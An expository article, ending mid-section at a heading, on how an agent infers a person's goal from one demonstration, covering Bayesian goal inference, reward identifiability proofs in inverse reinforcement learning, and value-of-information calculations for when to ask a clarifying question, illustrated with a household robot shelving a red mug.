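# Inferring intent from a single demonstration, and when an agent should ask instead of act

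## What one demonstration leaves open

Learning from demonstration is an approach in robotics and machine learning in which a person teaches a machine a task by doing it, instead of writing a program or a full description. A demonstration is one recorded instance of a person doing a task, or one input together with its desired output. The person's intent is the rule or goal they want the machine to follow in new situations. The machine has to infer this intent from the demonstration, and the inference is uncertain. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) points out that one task can lead to many different sequences of actions, depending on the room and the objects in it, and that one sequence of actions can serve many tasks. So the machine has to decide which goal to act on and whether to ask before acting.

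### A red mug on a table

In a hypothetical case, a household robot watches a person move a red mug, the only object on a table, to a shelf. The robot considers three goals the person might have.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Red mug alone | Next day: blue mug and red book |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Put mugs on the shelf | 0.6 | Move the mug | Move the mug, leave the book |
| B. Put red things on the shelf | 0.1 | Move the mug | Move the book, leave the mug |
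| C. Clear the table | 0.3 | Move the mug | Move both |

A candidate goal is any goal consistent with everything the person has shown so far. Its prior is how plausible it is before the robot sees the demonstration. The numbers in the table are arbitrary, though they fit the ordinary guess that people sort household objects by kind more often than by colour. The posterior is how plausible the goal is once the robot has taken the demonstration into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

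P(goal | demonstration) = P(demonstration | goal) × P(goal) / P(demonstration)

The likelihood, P(demonstration | goal), is the probability that a person with that goal would have done what this person did. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidates, so that the posteriors add up to 1. The red mug was the only thing on the table, so a person with any of the three goals would have moved it. The likelihood is therefore 1 in each case, and the posterior for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.6, the same as its prior. B stays at 0.1 and C at 0.3. The demonstration excludes some other goals, such as keeping the table set for breakfast, but it doesn't help distinguish between these three.

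The next day the table holds a blue mug and a red book, and the three goals call for three different actions. This problem is called underdetermination, where several candidate goals fit the evidence but diverge in some new case. Most of the robot's uncertainty is about the book. The mug should move under A and C, which together have probability 0.9, while the book should move under B and C, which together have probability 0.4.

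The demonstration fits all three goals equally well, so any preference among them comes from the prior. A richer space of goals makes the prior matter more. Zandonati and colleagues let their robot consider any goal that can be written as a short Python program, and they note that so many programs describe the same demonstration that the search degenerates without a prior.

### What else the person could have done

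Suppose the red book had already been on the table on the first day, and the person had moved the mug and left the book. Someone who wanted red things on the shelf would have moved the book too, and so would someone clearing the table. The likelihood under B and C therefore drops to 0, and A's posterior rises to 1. The person's movements are the same as before, but this time they passed up another option. How much a demonstration reveals about intent depends on what else the person could have done.

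Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn this into a general account. They write a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, which the agent tries to accumulate. A demonstration is then a choice from a set of options, usually every path of movement the person could have shown, and the person picks better options more often:

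P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best option for their goal. At β = 0 they choose at random. In the limit as β goes to infinity, they never err, and the demonstration rules out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher.

Suppose each goal in the mug case awards one point for every object that ends up where the goal requires it. With the book on the table and β = 2, leaving the book behind raises the probability of A from 0.6 to about 0.92 and lowers B to 0.02 and C to 0.06. This is strong evidence for A, but it doesn't rule out the other goals, because a person with goal C sometimes forgets a book. With only the mug on the table, the formula gives the same likelihood under all three goals for any β, so the posterior equals the prior.

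This inference depends on the robot considering the right set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may not, since a demonstration doesn't list them. If the book was out of reach, the person could only move the mug or leave it, and the posterior goes back to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A robot that overlooked the person's reach would settle on A with too much confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, object to assistive robots making this mistake by assuming that every user, including users with physical disabilities, can give any demonstration. They prove that assuming too few options has a better worst case than assuming too many. The mug case suggests why, since a robot that assumes too few options keeps its prior, while one that assumes too many becomes sure of something false.

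A demonstration can also be ambiguous because the person's attention is limited. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and moves it sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. Either they don't care about the laptop or they had no attention to spare for it, and the behaviour is the same in both cases. Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, treat these as the ones the person may have neglected, and have the robot ask about them. This variation can't be measured from a single demonstration, so a robot that has seen only one needs another way to identify what to ask about.

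### Rewards, policies and programs

The most direct way to learn from a demonstration is to copy the person's policy, which maps every state to an action. But the first day's demonstration covers only a table with one red mug on it. A robot that has inferred a reward function, or a goal in some other form, can work out what to do about a book. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how far it can succeed, given that infinitely many reward functions may fit any behaviour in one fixed environment.

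The corresponding task in software is programming by example, which generates a program from input-output pairs that a user supplies. A spreadsheet user who types "Smith" next to "John Smith" may want the last word, everything after the first space, or the last five characters. If the next row is "Mary Ann Lee", programs for these three rules return "Lee", "Ann Lee" and "n Lee". This is the same problem as the red mug, with programs in place of household goals, and Bayes' rule applies in the same way.

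### What the agent can do about it

With the blue mug and the red book on the table, the robot can act on the most likely goal by moving the mug and leaving the book, which is right with probability 0.6. If the person wanted the table clear, the job is half done. If they wanted red things on the shelf, the robot should have moved the book instead of the mug.

It can also make a query, which is any request for information about intent. Merker and colleagues list three types from earlier research. In a label query, the robot proposes an action, such as moving the book, and asks whether it is correct. In a demonstration query, it asks the person to deal with this table themselves. In a feature query, it asks whether colour matters. The robot treats the answer as further evidence. If it asks whether the red book should go on the shelf, "no" leaves only A, while "yes" leaves B at 0.25 and C at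 0.75, so the robot could still be unsure about the mug. Asking is worthwhile if the value of information, meaning the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of now, exceeds the burden of asking.

A third option is to do something easily undone and watch the reaction. The robot puts the blue mug on the shelf in plain view and waits. If the person takes it down and shelves the book, they had goal B; if they add the book, goal C. If they do nothing, that favours A, though they may not have looked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that counts a user's likely correction as part of the value of acting. In tests on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user, asking first was often no better, by the agent's estimate, than answering and being open to correction. The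 tests used incomplete requests rather than demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies wherever corrections are easy, as with a mug on a shelf.

A wrong guess about intent is hard to undo if the robot clears the table by throwing the book away. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an agent that pursues reward under uncertainty but pauses to get more information when its next step would destroy option value, meaning its ability to serve other goals the person may turn out to have.

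Finally, the robot can stay still. In the mug case this is wrong under all three goals, since each requires something to move, but it does no damage and leaves the person free to give an order. Most of these options are old. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that estimated from an open email how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in its guess. When it could not determine the day, it displayed the whole week. Horvitz recommended "doing less" in this way under uncertainty because it brings the user closer to the goal and leaves little to undo.

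Some uncertainty is about facts rather than the user's intent. If the robot can't tell whether the shelf has room, it should look at the shelf instead of asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty, with one mode for asking the user questions and another for checking facts.

### Showing and telling

Much of the research on when agents should ask concerns underspecified instructions, which leave out something needed to identify the intended action. If someone says "Put it on the shelf" about the red mug, A, B and C all remain possible for the next day, just as they do after the demonstration. The same mathematics applies to instructions and demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat an utterance as a choice among the things the person could have said, so a robot can estimate how likely someone with goal B would be to use those words.

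Unlike someone giving a demonstration, a speaker can name the feature that matters. "Mugs go on the shelf" specifies the kind of object and leaves out the colour. A person who lifts a red mug shows its colour, its shape and its place on the table all at once, and has no way to single one out. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) measured how much naming the feature helps. They showed people two labelled sentences that differed in two respects, such as whether they mentioned an animal and whether they mentioned an outdoor place, and asked for the label of a third. When the instruction didn't name the relevant feature, people generally scored about 50%, which is chance. When it did, they made no errors in five of the six tasks. On the negation task, people scored 100% even when the feature wasn't named, probably because a "not" stands out, which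 suggests they had a prior favouring that feature.

Naming a feature helps only if both the speaker and the listener can perceive it. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, paired people as teacher and learner in a game where the colour and shape of objects determined their value. When teachers typed messages, learners scored 100 on average if the teacher could see the colours and shapes. If the teacher could see only the values, they scored 59, no better than learners with no teacher. When teachers demonstrated instead, the average scores in these two conditions were 98 and 105. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, then varied the difficulty of the rule. The advantage of language over demonstration grew as the rule became more complex, and learners who had only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. With moderately complex rules, teachers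 found demonstrating easy while their learners found the task hard. In both studies the teacher taught over ten rounds, so a learner with one demonstration would presumably do worse.

An instruction and a demonstration can also clarify each other. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a person tells a robot arm to "stay away" without saying from what, and guides it along a curved path. A language model compares that path with the shortest one between the same two points, which serves as the option the person passed up, and infers which object the person was avoiding. Across six preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

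Another difference limits what research on instructions can establish about demonstrations. An instruction often visibly lacks a detail, such as the date in a meeting request, and an agent can learn to notice when something is missing. The demonstration with the red mug looks complete, so the agent can find the ambiguity only by considering other possible goals and tables it has not yet seen.

### Kinds of evidence

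Proofs show which goals an agent could infer from unlimited data about a person's behaviour, under assumptions such as that the person never errs. Calculations show when asking is better than acting, once someone has estimated how bad a mistake and an interruption would be. Researchers have to run experiments with people to learn whether their priors are anything like 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Experiments with robots, program synthesisers and language models test whether a particular system recovers a goal that the experimenters already know, usually in a narrow setting. Benchmarks often replace the person with a simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that answers the agent's questions. This makes thousands of trials practical, but a simulated user may not get tired of questions or change its mind as a person might. Logs from deployed agents come from real users doing real work and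 can show how often agents stop to ask and how often people interrupt them, but they mostly don't record what the users intended.

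## Proofs about which goals behaviour can reveal

A robot that watched the person shelve things for years would learn far more than it could from one demonstration, but it still might not learn what they want. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have found three obstacles. First, a demonstration shows what the person does in only a few situations. Second, many different reward functions could explain the person's behaviour even if the robot knew what they would do in every situation. Third, almost any reward function fits if the robot doesn't know how the person gets from goals to actions, including which mistakes they make.

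Most of the proofs assume unlimited data, so they set an upper limit on what one demonstration can reveal. An observer who can't identify a goal from unlimited data can't identify it from one demonstration either. Even a goal that unlimited data would identify may remain unclear after a single demonstration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) leaves to future work the question of how much a small dataset reveals.

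### Situations the person never faced

The proofs describe an environment by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so a person with a low γ is impatient.

Suppose the table in the mug case can hold any combination of a red mug, a blue mug, a red book and a blue book, which makes 16 states, including the empty table. The demonstration covers two of them. The person shelves the red mug when it is the only object on the table, and stops when the table is empty. We can only guess what they would do in the other 14 states.

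Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who knows the whole policy from one who has seen only a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions. A reward function is consistent with a trajectory if at least one of its optimal policies matches what the person did in the states they visited. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the person always acts optimally, the only limit on the reward in unvisited states is that it can't be so high that the person should have left their path to collect it. For example, if the person could have thrown the red mug onto the lawn and didn't, the observer can rule out a large reward for mugs on the lawn, but the reward for shelving a book could be anything.

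An observer can estimate a person's policy by counting how often they take each action in each state, and the estimate converges to the true policy if the person visits every state infinitely often (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). After one demonstration, the observer has no data on most states and has seen only one action in any state the person visited once. More demonstrations help, but not with states the person avoids or can't reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to environments with continuous states and actions, where the reward can change freely on any event that has probability zero under the person's policy.

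### Many rewards for one policy

Amin and Singh find three sources of ambiguity that remain even when the observer knows the whole policy. One is the constant reward function, which gives the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour, including shelving mugs, is consistent with it. Another is rescaling. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or cents. They call these two ambiguities representational and regard them as harmless.

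The remaining source of ambiguity is that behaviour in one environment may not be enough to identify the goal. Two reward functions can make the same policy optimal in the environment where the observer watched, but different policies optimal elsewhere. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental because watching the person in another environment can remove it. An example is the choice between "mugs on the shelf" and "red things on the shelf".

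Reward shaping is a systematic way to construct such alternatives. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s' is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. When the agent enters s', it receives γΦ(s'). One step later Φ(s') is subtracted, and discounting multiplies that subtraction by γ, so the two cancel. Along the whole path, only the first term, −Φ(start), remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

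### A switch that breaks

A small example shows when this matters. An agent can be in one of two states, L or R, and has two actions, stay and switch. Switching always moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for staying in R and 0 for everything else. Let Φ(R) = 6 and Φ(L) = 0.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
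| L, switch | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 0 = 3 |
| R, stay | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = −2 |
| R, switch | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 6 = −6 |

Under the true reward, staying in R forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, so the agent should go to R and stay there. Under the shaped reward, staying in R forever is worth −4, while leaving is worth at most −5.5, because it gives −6 immediately and then at most 1 from L, which is halved to 0.5. From L, switching and then staying in R is worth 3 − 2 = 1, while staying in L forever is worth 0. The best policy is the same under both rewards, so an observer who watches the agent move from L to R and stay there can't tell which of the two rewards it has.

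Then the switch in L breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in L. Under the true reward, an agent in R should stay there. But a machine that has learned the table of shaped rewards still assigns 3 to every press of the switch in L, so pressing it forever gives 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6. Leaving R gives −6 plus the discounted value of pressing the switch, which is half of 6, for a total of −3. Staying gives −4, so the machine leaves R and presses the broken switch forever, even though the ambiguity between the true and shaped rewards did no harm before the switch broke.

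If the reward depends on the next state as well, the machine can attach the 3 to arriving in R instead of to pressing the switch. The shaping formula then gives 0 for a press that leaves the agent in L, and the machine behaves well. But Skalse and colleagues prove that this repair creates a new problem. While the switch worked, a press in L never left the agent in L, so the behaviour puts no limit on the reward for that event, which could be 0, 3 or 100. In general, for a broad class of data that includes full knowledge of the policy, the learned reward could be anything for any action whose consequences have changed.

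The shaped reward in the table is odd, and a sensible prior would give it little weight. These proofs establish which rewards fit the behaviour but don't address how plausible each one is.

### Watching the same goal in two settings

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much ambiguity remains for one kind of agent. An entropy-regularised agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which rises as it spreads them more evenly over the available actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, much like the error-prone person in Jeon and colleagues' formula. An observer can therefore use the frequency of its errors to infer how much better one action is than another. If it stays in R nine times as often as it switches, the total value of staying exceeds that of switching by λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ. A perfect agent would always stay,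 and an observer could learn only that staying is better.

The theorem states that, for a known policy, discount factor and environment, an observer can choose any value function v and find exactly one reward that fits. A value function gives the total an agent can expect from each state onwards. The reward is:

reward(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, and n unknowns are left over. In the example with L and R there are four rewards and two independent observations, which leaves the values of L and R free. The cause is that a person's choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, added together,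 and an observer sees only the result.

One response is to fix the free numbers by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. In the example, setting the reward for switching to 0 in both states leaves only the true reward. Setting the reward for staying to 0 instead gives a reward for switching of 1 in L and −2 in R, which is wrong. The behaviour fits both rewards, so a convention recovers the true reward only if the true reward satisfies it.

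A second demonstrator can supply the missing evidence. Suppose another agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9. Under the true reward, it too goes to R and stays. Under the shaped reward, staying in R gives −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20, so the agent would do better to take a single −6 to return to L and then stay there at 0 per step. An observer who sees it settle in R can therefore rule out the shaped reward. This works because the shaping terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The observer can also rule out the shaped reward in a different environment, by seeing an agent stay in R after the switch has broken.

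Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to an added constant, provided that only constant shaping cancels in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition a computer can check. When only the discount factor differs, they subtract each action's transition probabilities from those of a reference action and stack the results into a matrix. The number of independent rows must be one less than the number of states. For L and R, the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), of which one is independent, so two discount factors are enough.

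Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. They show that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of environments to remove all the experimental ambiguity. Few people would give a robot that much control over their home, but Amin and Singh also treat the case where the observer picks from a fixed list of environments.

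The theorem doesn't apply if two people with different discount factors also want different things. Cao and colleagues note that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators is enough, even with unlimited data, if part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including people's actions. For example, a person may love rainy days, but they can't make it rain, so their love of rain affects none of their choices.

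### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

An agent can shelve a person's mugs without knowing whether that person loves rain, because the answer doesn't affect the task. Skalse and colleagues formalise this idea. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, and separately group those that would give the same result in the intended use. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions in the same data group are also in the same use group. By this test, a demonstrator's full policy is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but not to guarantee good behaviour in an environment that works differently.

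*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives examples of both uses. Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Those recommendations presumably cover much the same roads people already drove on, so many of the rewards that fit the trip data would work equally well. Gillingham and colleagues had a harder task. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, and they wanted to predict what people would do under much lower taxes. They needed preferences that remain valid in a changed environment, and they had to make assumptions about how people choose.

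*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to settings with several agents. It looks for a reward that preserves how the agents respond to each other, rather than the exact reward. Even this weaker aim can fail if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

The same framework covers what a robot could learn by asking a person which of two courses of action they prefer. Skalse and colleagues show that if people's answers are noisy in a known way, with more mistakes when the options are close in value, then unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If people answer without error, comparisons reveal only the order of the options. A robot could then know that someone prefers a shelved mug to a mug on the table, and a mug on the table to a broken one, without knowing whether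 they would accept a 5% risk of breaking the mug to get it shelved. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of information reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something that the other leaves open. This gives a mathematical reason to follow a demonstration with a question instead of another demonstration.

Where no further evidence is available, a machine can choose an action that does tolerably well under every reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose picking the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Applied to the blue mug and the red book, with a loss of one point for each object in the wrong place, their rule gives the following:

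| Action | Loss if goal A (mugs) | Loss if goal B (red things) | Loss if goal C (clear table) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mug | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Move the book | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Move both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under this rule, the robot moves both objects, although its prior makes goal C only half as likely as goal A. With the prior of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, moving only the mug has an expected loss of 0.5, against 0.7 for moving both. The rule ignores the prior because it is meant for cases where nobody can supply one. The number in the last column may be more useful than the choice of action. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for a given use. If it is too high, the machine needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Skalse and colleagues' test would show only that the evidence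 is insufficient here, without giving the size of the possible loss.

Another option is to assume something about the form of the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study people whose goals change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because a different reward could apply at every moment. They consider two priors. Under the sparsity prior, the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the behaviour, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds, in polynomial time, an explanation with the fewest possible reward changes. Under the rank prior, the reward is a weighted combination of a few features, which the algorithm must also find. Finding the smallest number of features is harder, and they solve an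 approximation of that problem.

If a person carries dishes to the sink and then wipes the counter, the sparsity prior would lead the algorithm to infer two successive goals instead of a new one at every step. This seems reasonable, but the algorithm would also infer only a few goals for someone whose goals really did change every few seconds. It also assumes that the person chooses as an entropy-regularised agent does.

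### When nobody knows how the person chooses

All of these results assume the observer knows how goals lead to actions. Real people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and an observer who doesn't know which of their actions are mistakes has a more serious problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward, which is what they want, and a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and a reward and planner fit it if the planner turns that reward into that policy.

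Any reward whatsoever belongs to some pair that fits, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such degenerate pairs:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person's only reward is for doing exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
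- The person's only reward is for not doing what they do, and their planner always picks the worst action.

Any sensible pair also has a negated version that fits the same behaviour. Someone who puts mugs on the shelf may want them there and be fairly good at getting what they want, or may want them off the shelf and be just as bad at it. A machine that acted on the second goal would take the mugs down.

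Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can be wrong in the same way in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't select the right pair. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward generates the policy and takes only one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each of the three degenerate pairs from the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit, to within a small constant that depends on the programming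 language. The negated twin differs from the original by two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can barely separate them.

The argument also requires that the sensible pair be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. Their reasons are that a realistic planner has to specify how strongly each bias operates in each case, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of attempts to find a simple theory have failed.

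One objection to this part of the argument is that a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate complex behaviour. The argument would also count against physics, where the history of the universe can be split into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, for instance with an empty beginning and a single law that lists everything that happens. Yet the preference for simple laws has served physicists well. A possible reply is that someone who only wants predictions can use any split that predicts correctly, but a machine that is meant to help has to know which part is the goal and which part is the mistake, so that it can pursue the goal without copying the mistake. The objection also doesn't affect the negated twin, whose near-equal complexity doesn't depend on the conjecture.

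### Assumptions that restore some information

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they haven't derived from observed behaviour alone. Even the modest assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random rules out the negated twin of any sensible pair, the person who always picks the worst action, and the person who wants nothing, who can't do better than chance. It doesn't rule out the person whose only reward is for doing exactly what they do, since they succeed completely. Excluding them takes a further assumption, such as that people's goals concern mugs and tables instead of their own movements.

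Researchers are still studying how much such assumptions can recover. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume only that the person is learning. In one version, the person's average shortfall from the best they could have done shrinks towards zero. In the other, they gradually come to choose as an error-prone expert would, taking better actions more often. The researchers prove guarantees about the inferred reward for some methods, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on how it will behave in environments where nobody has observed it, and such bounds may be enough for a cautious machine.

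People who make systematic mistakes can reveal more about their goals than perfectly rational people do, if the observer models those mistakes accurately. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver about to merge. A rational driver merges in the same way whether they like high speeds or low ones, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference. In simulations with 64 candidate rewards and behaviour of up to 30 steps, nearly every type of bias they tested made the reward easier to infer at some strength, provided that the observer knew the type and strength of the bias. Treating a systematically biased person as if they made only random errors could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than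 assuming random error. The tests used simulated people because a real person's true reward is unknown, so there is nothing to check the inference against.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any model of human choice will be wrong to some extent. They derive conditions for how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong too. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a mistaken belief about the person's options was sometimes catastrophic. A robot would make this kind of mistake if it overlooked that the book was out of reach.

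The remaining option is to stop relying on observation alone. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof about systems whose only information about a person is an archive of what they have written and reported. Suppose two possible versions of the person would produce exactly the same archive but prefer different actions. Any procedure that uses only the archive gives the same answer, or the same mix of answers, in both cases. Its chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however large the archive grows. A direct and reliable statement from the person can distinguish the two versions, as can an intervention that makes them behave differently. An answer is itself behaviour, so relying on it still requires assuming that people who say they want the mug on the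 shelf usually do, but that is a much smaller assumption than a complete model of how people make mistakes.

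## Calculations of when a question is worth its cost

Asking the person can settle what watching them leaves open, but it takes their time and attention. In the 1960s the decision theorists Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard worked out how to compare the two. They gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and calculated how much more utility someone can expect if they act after hearing an answer:

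value of information = sum over answers of P(answer) × (expected utility of the best action after that answer) − (expected utility of the best action now)

An agent should ask if this value exceeds the cost of asking. Doing nothing counts as one of the actions.

### The mug in numbers

In the mug case, the robot faces a blue mug and a red book. It assigns probability 0.6 to the person wanting mugs on the shelf (A), 0.1 to wanting red things on the shelf (B) and 0.3 to wanting a clear table (C). Suppose doing what the person intended is worth 10, doing something else is worth −10, and standing still when something should have moved is worth 0. A half-right action counts as wrong to keep the arithmetic simple.

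Moving only the mug yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, which beats standing still (0), moving both objects (−4) and moving only the book (−8). If the person truthfully named their goal, the robot would get 10 whichever goal it was. The answer is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot should ask unless the question costs more than that.

The value changes with the situation:

| Situation | Best action now | Its expected utility | Value of a perfect answer |
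|---|---|---|---|
| Blue mug and red book, wrong action worth −10 | Move the mug | 2 | 8 |
| Same objects, wrong action easily undone (worth 8) | Move the mug | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Only a blue mug, wrong action worth −10 | Move the mug | 8 | 2 |
| Robot 95% sure, wrong action worth −200 | Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

When the table holds only a blue mug, goals A and C both call for moving it, and only goal B calls for leaving it. The robot is as unsure about the goal as before, but less of that uncertainty affects what it should do. In the last row, the robot is throwing things away and is 95% sure which object the person wants discarded. Acting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so the robot should do nothing if it can't ask.

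A fixed confidence threshold can't be right in all these situations. If a question costs 1, the robot should act at 60% confidence when mistakes are easy to undo, and ask at 95% confidence when a mistake costs 200. Provided that acting is better than doing nothing, it also beats asking for a perfect answer when

(1 − p) × (utility of the right action − utility of a wrong one) < cost of asking

where p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right. With a cost of 1, the robot needs to be 50% sure if a wrong action is worth 8, 95% sure if it is worth −10, and 99.5% sure if it is worth −200.

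How sure an agent should be before acting also depends on how much each check reduces its reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) consider an agent looking for a prize in one of several boxes. Each check multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ, and the agent should stop checking and choose a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ. The agent should therefore be more than 95% sure if each check takes 5% off the prize, but only more than 50% sure if each check halves it.

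### Which question to ask

A yes-or-no question may settle only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the mug and the book are on the table, and the robot asks whether the book should go on the shelf. The answer "no" has probability 0.6 and leads to a utility of 10. If the answer is "yes", the robot moves both objects, which is right with probability 0.75 and gives an expected utility of 5. The average over the two answers, weighted by probability, is 8, which makes the question worth 6. Asking whether the mug should go on the shelf is worth only 2, because the likely answer, "yes", leaves the robot unsure about the book.

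Some systems ask whichever question most reduces their uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a question may be irrelevant to the task. With the lone blue mug, for example, asking whether the person wants the whole table clear would give the robot 0.88 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Asking whether colour matters would give it only 0.47 bits. But the robot would move the mug whatever it learned about clearing the table, so that answer is worth nothing, while the answer about colour is worth 2.

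*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in a benchmark of planning problems. The benchmark hides facts from an agent and uses an optimisation program to calculate how much each one matters to the plan. In one problem, the agent has to blend candy ingredients without knowing the current prices of glucose syrup and maltose. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowers the profit, so the agent has no reason to ask about the syrup.

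An answer can also be useful by giving the agent permission to act, even if it doesn't change what the agent believes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) concludes that an answer has no positive value as information unless it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent may do, or the value of its later actions.

Practical systems often look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful in combination. In one of the planning problems by Tang and colleagues, an agent schedules shared rides without knowing that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes. Learning this limit doesn't change the best plan if the agent knows none of the other hidden facts, but it does if the agent knows all of them. An agent that valued each question separately at the start would therefore see no reason to ask about the limit.

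### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

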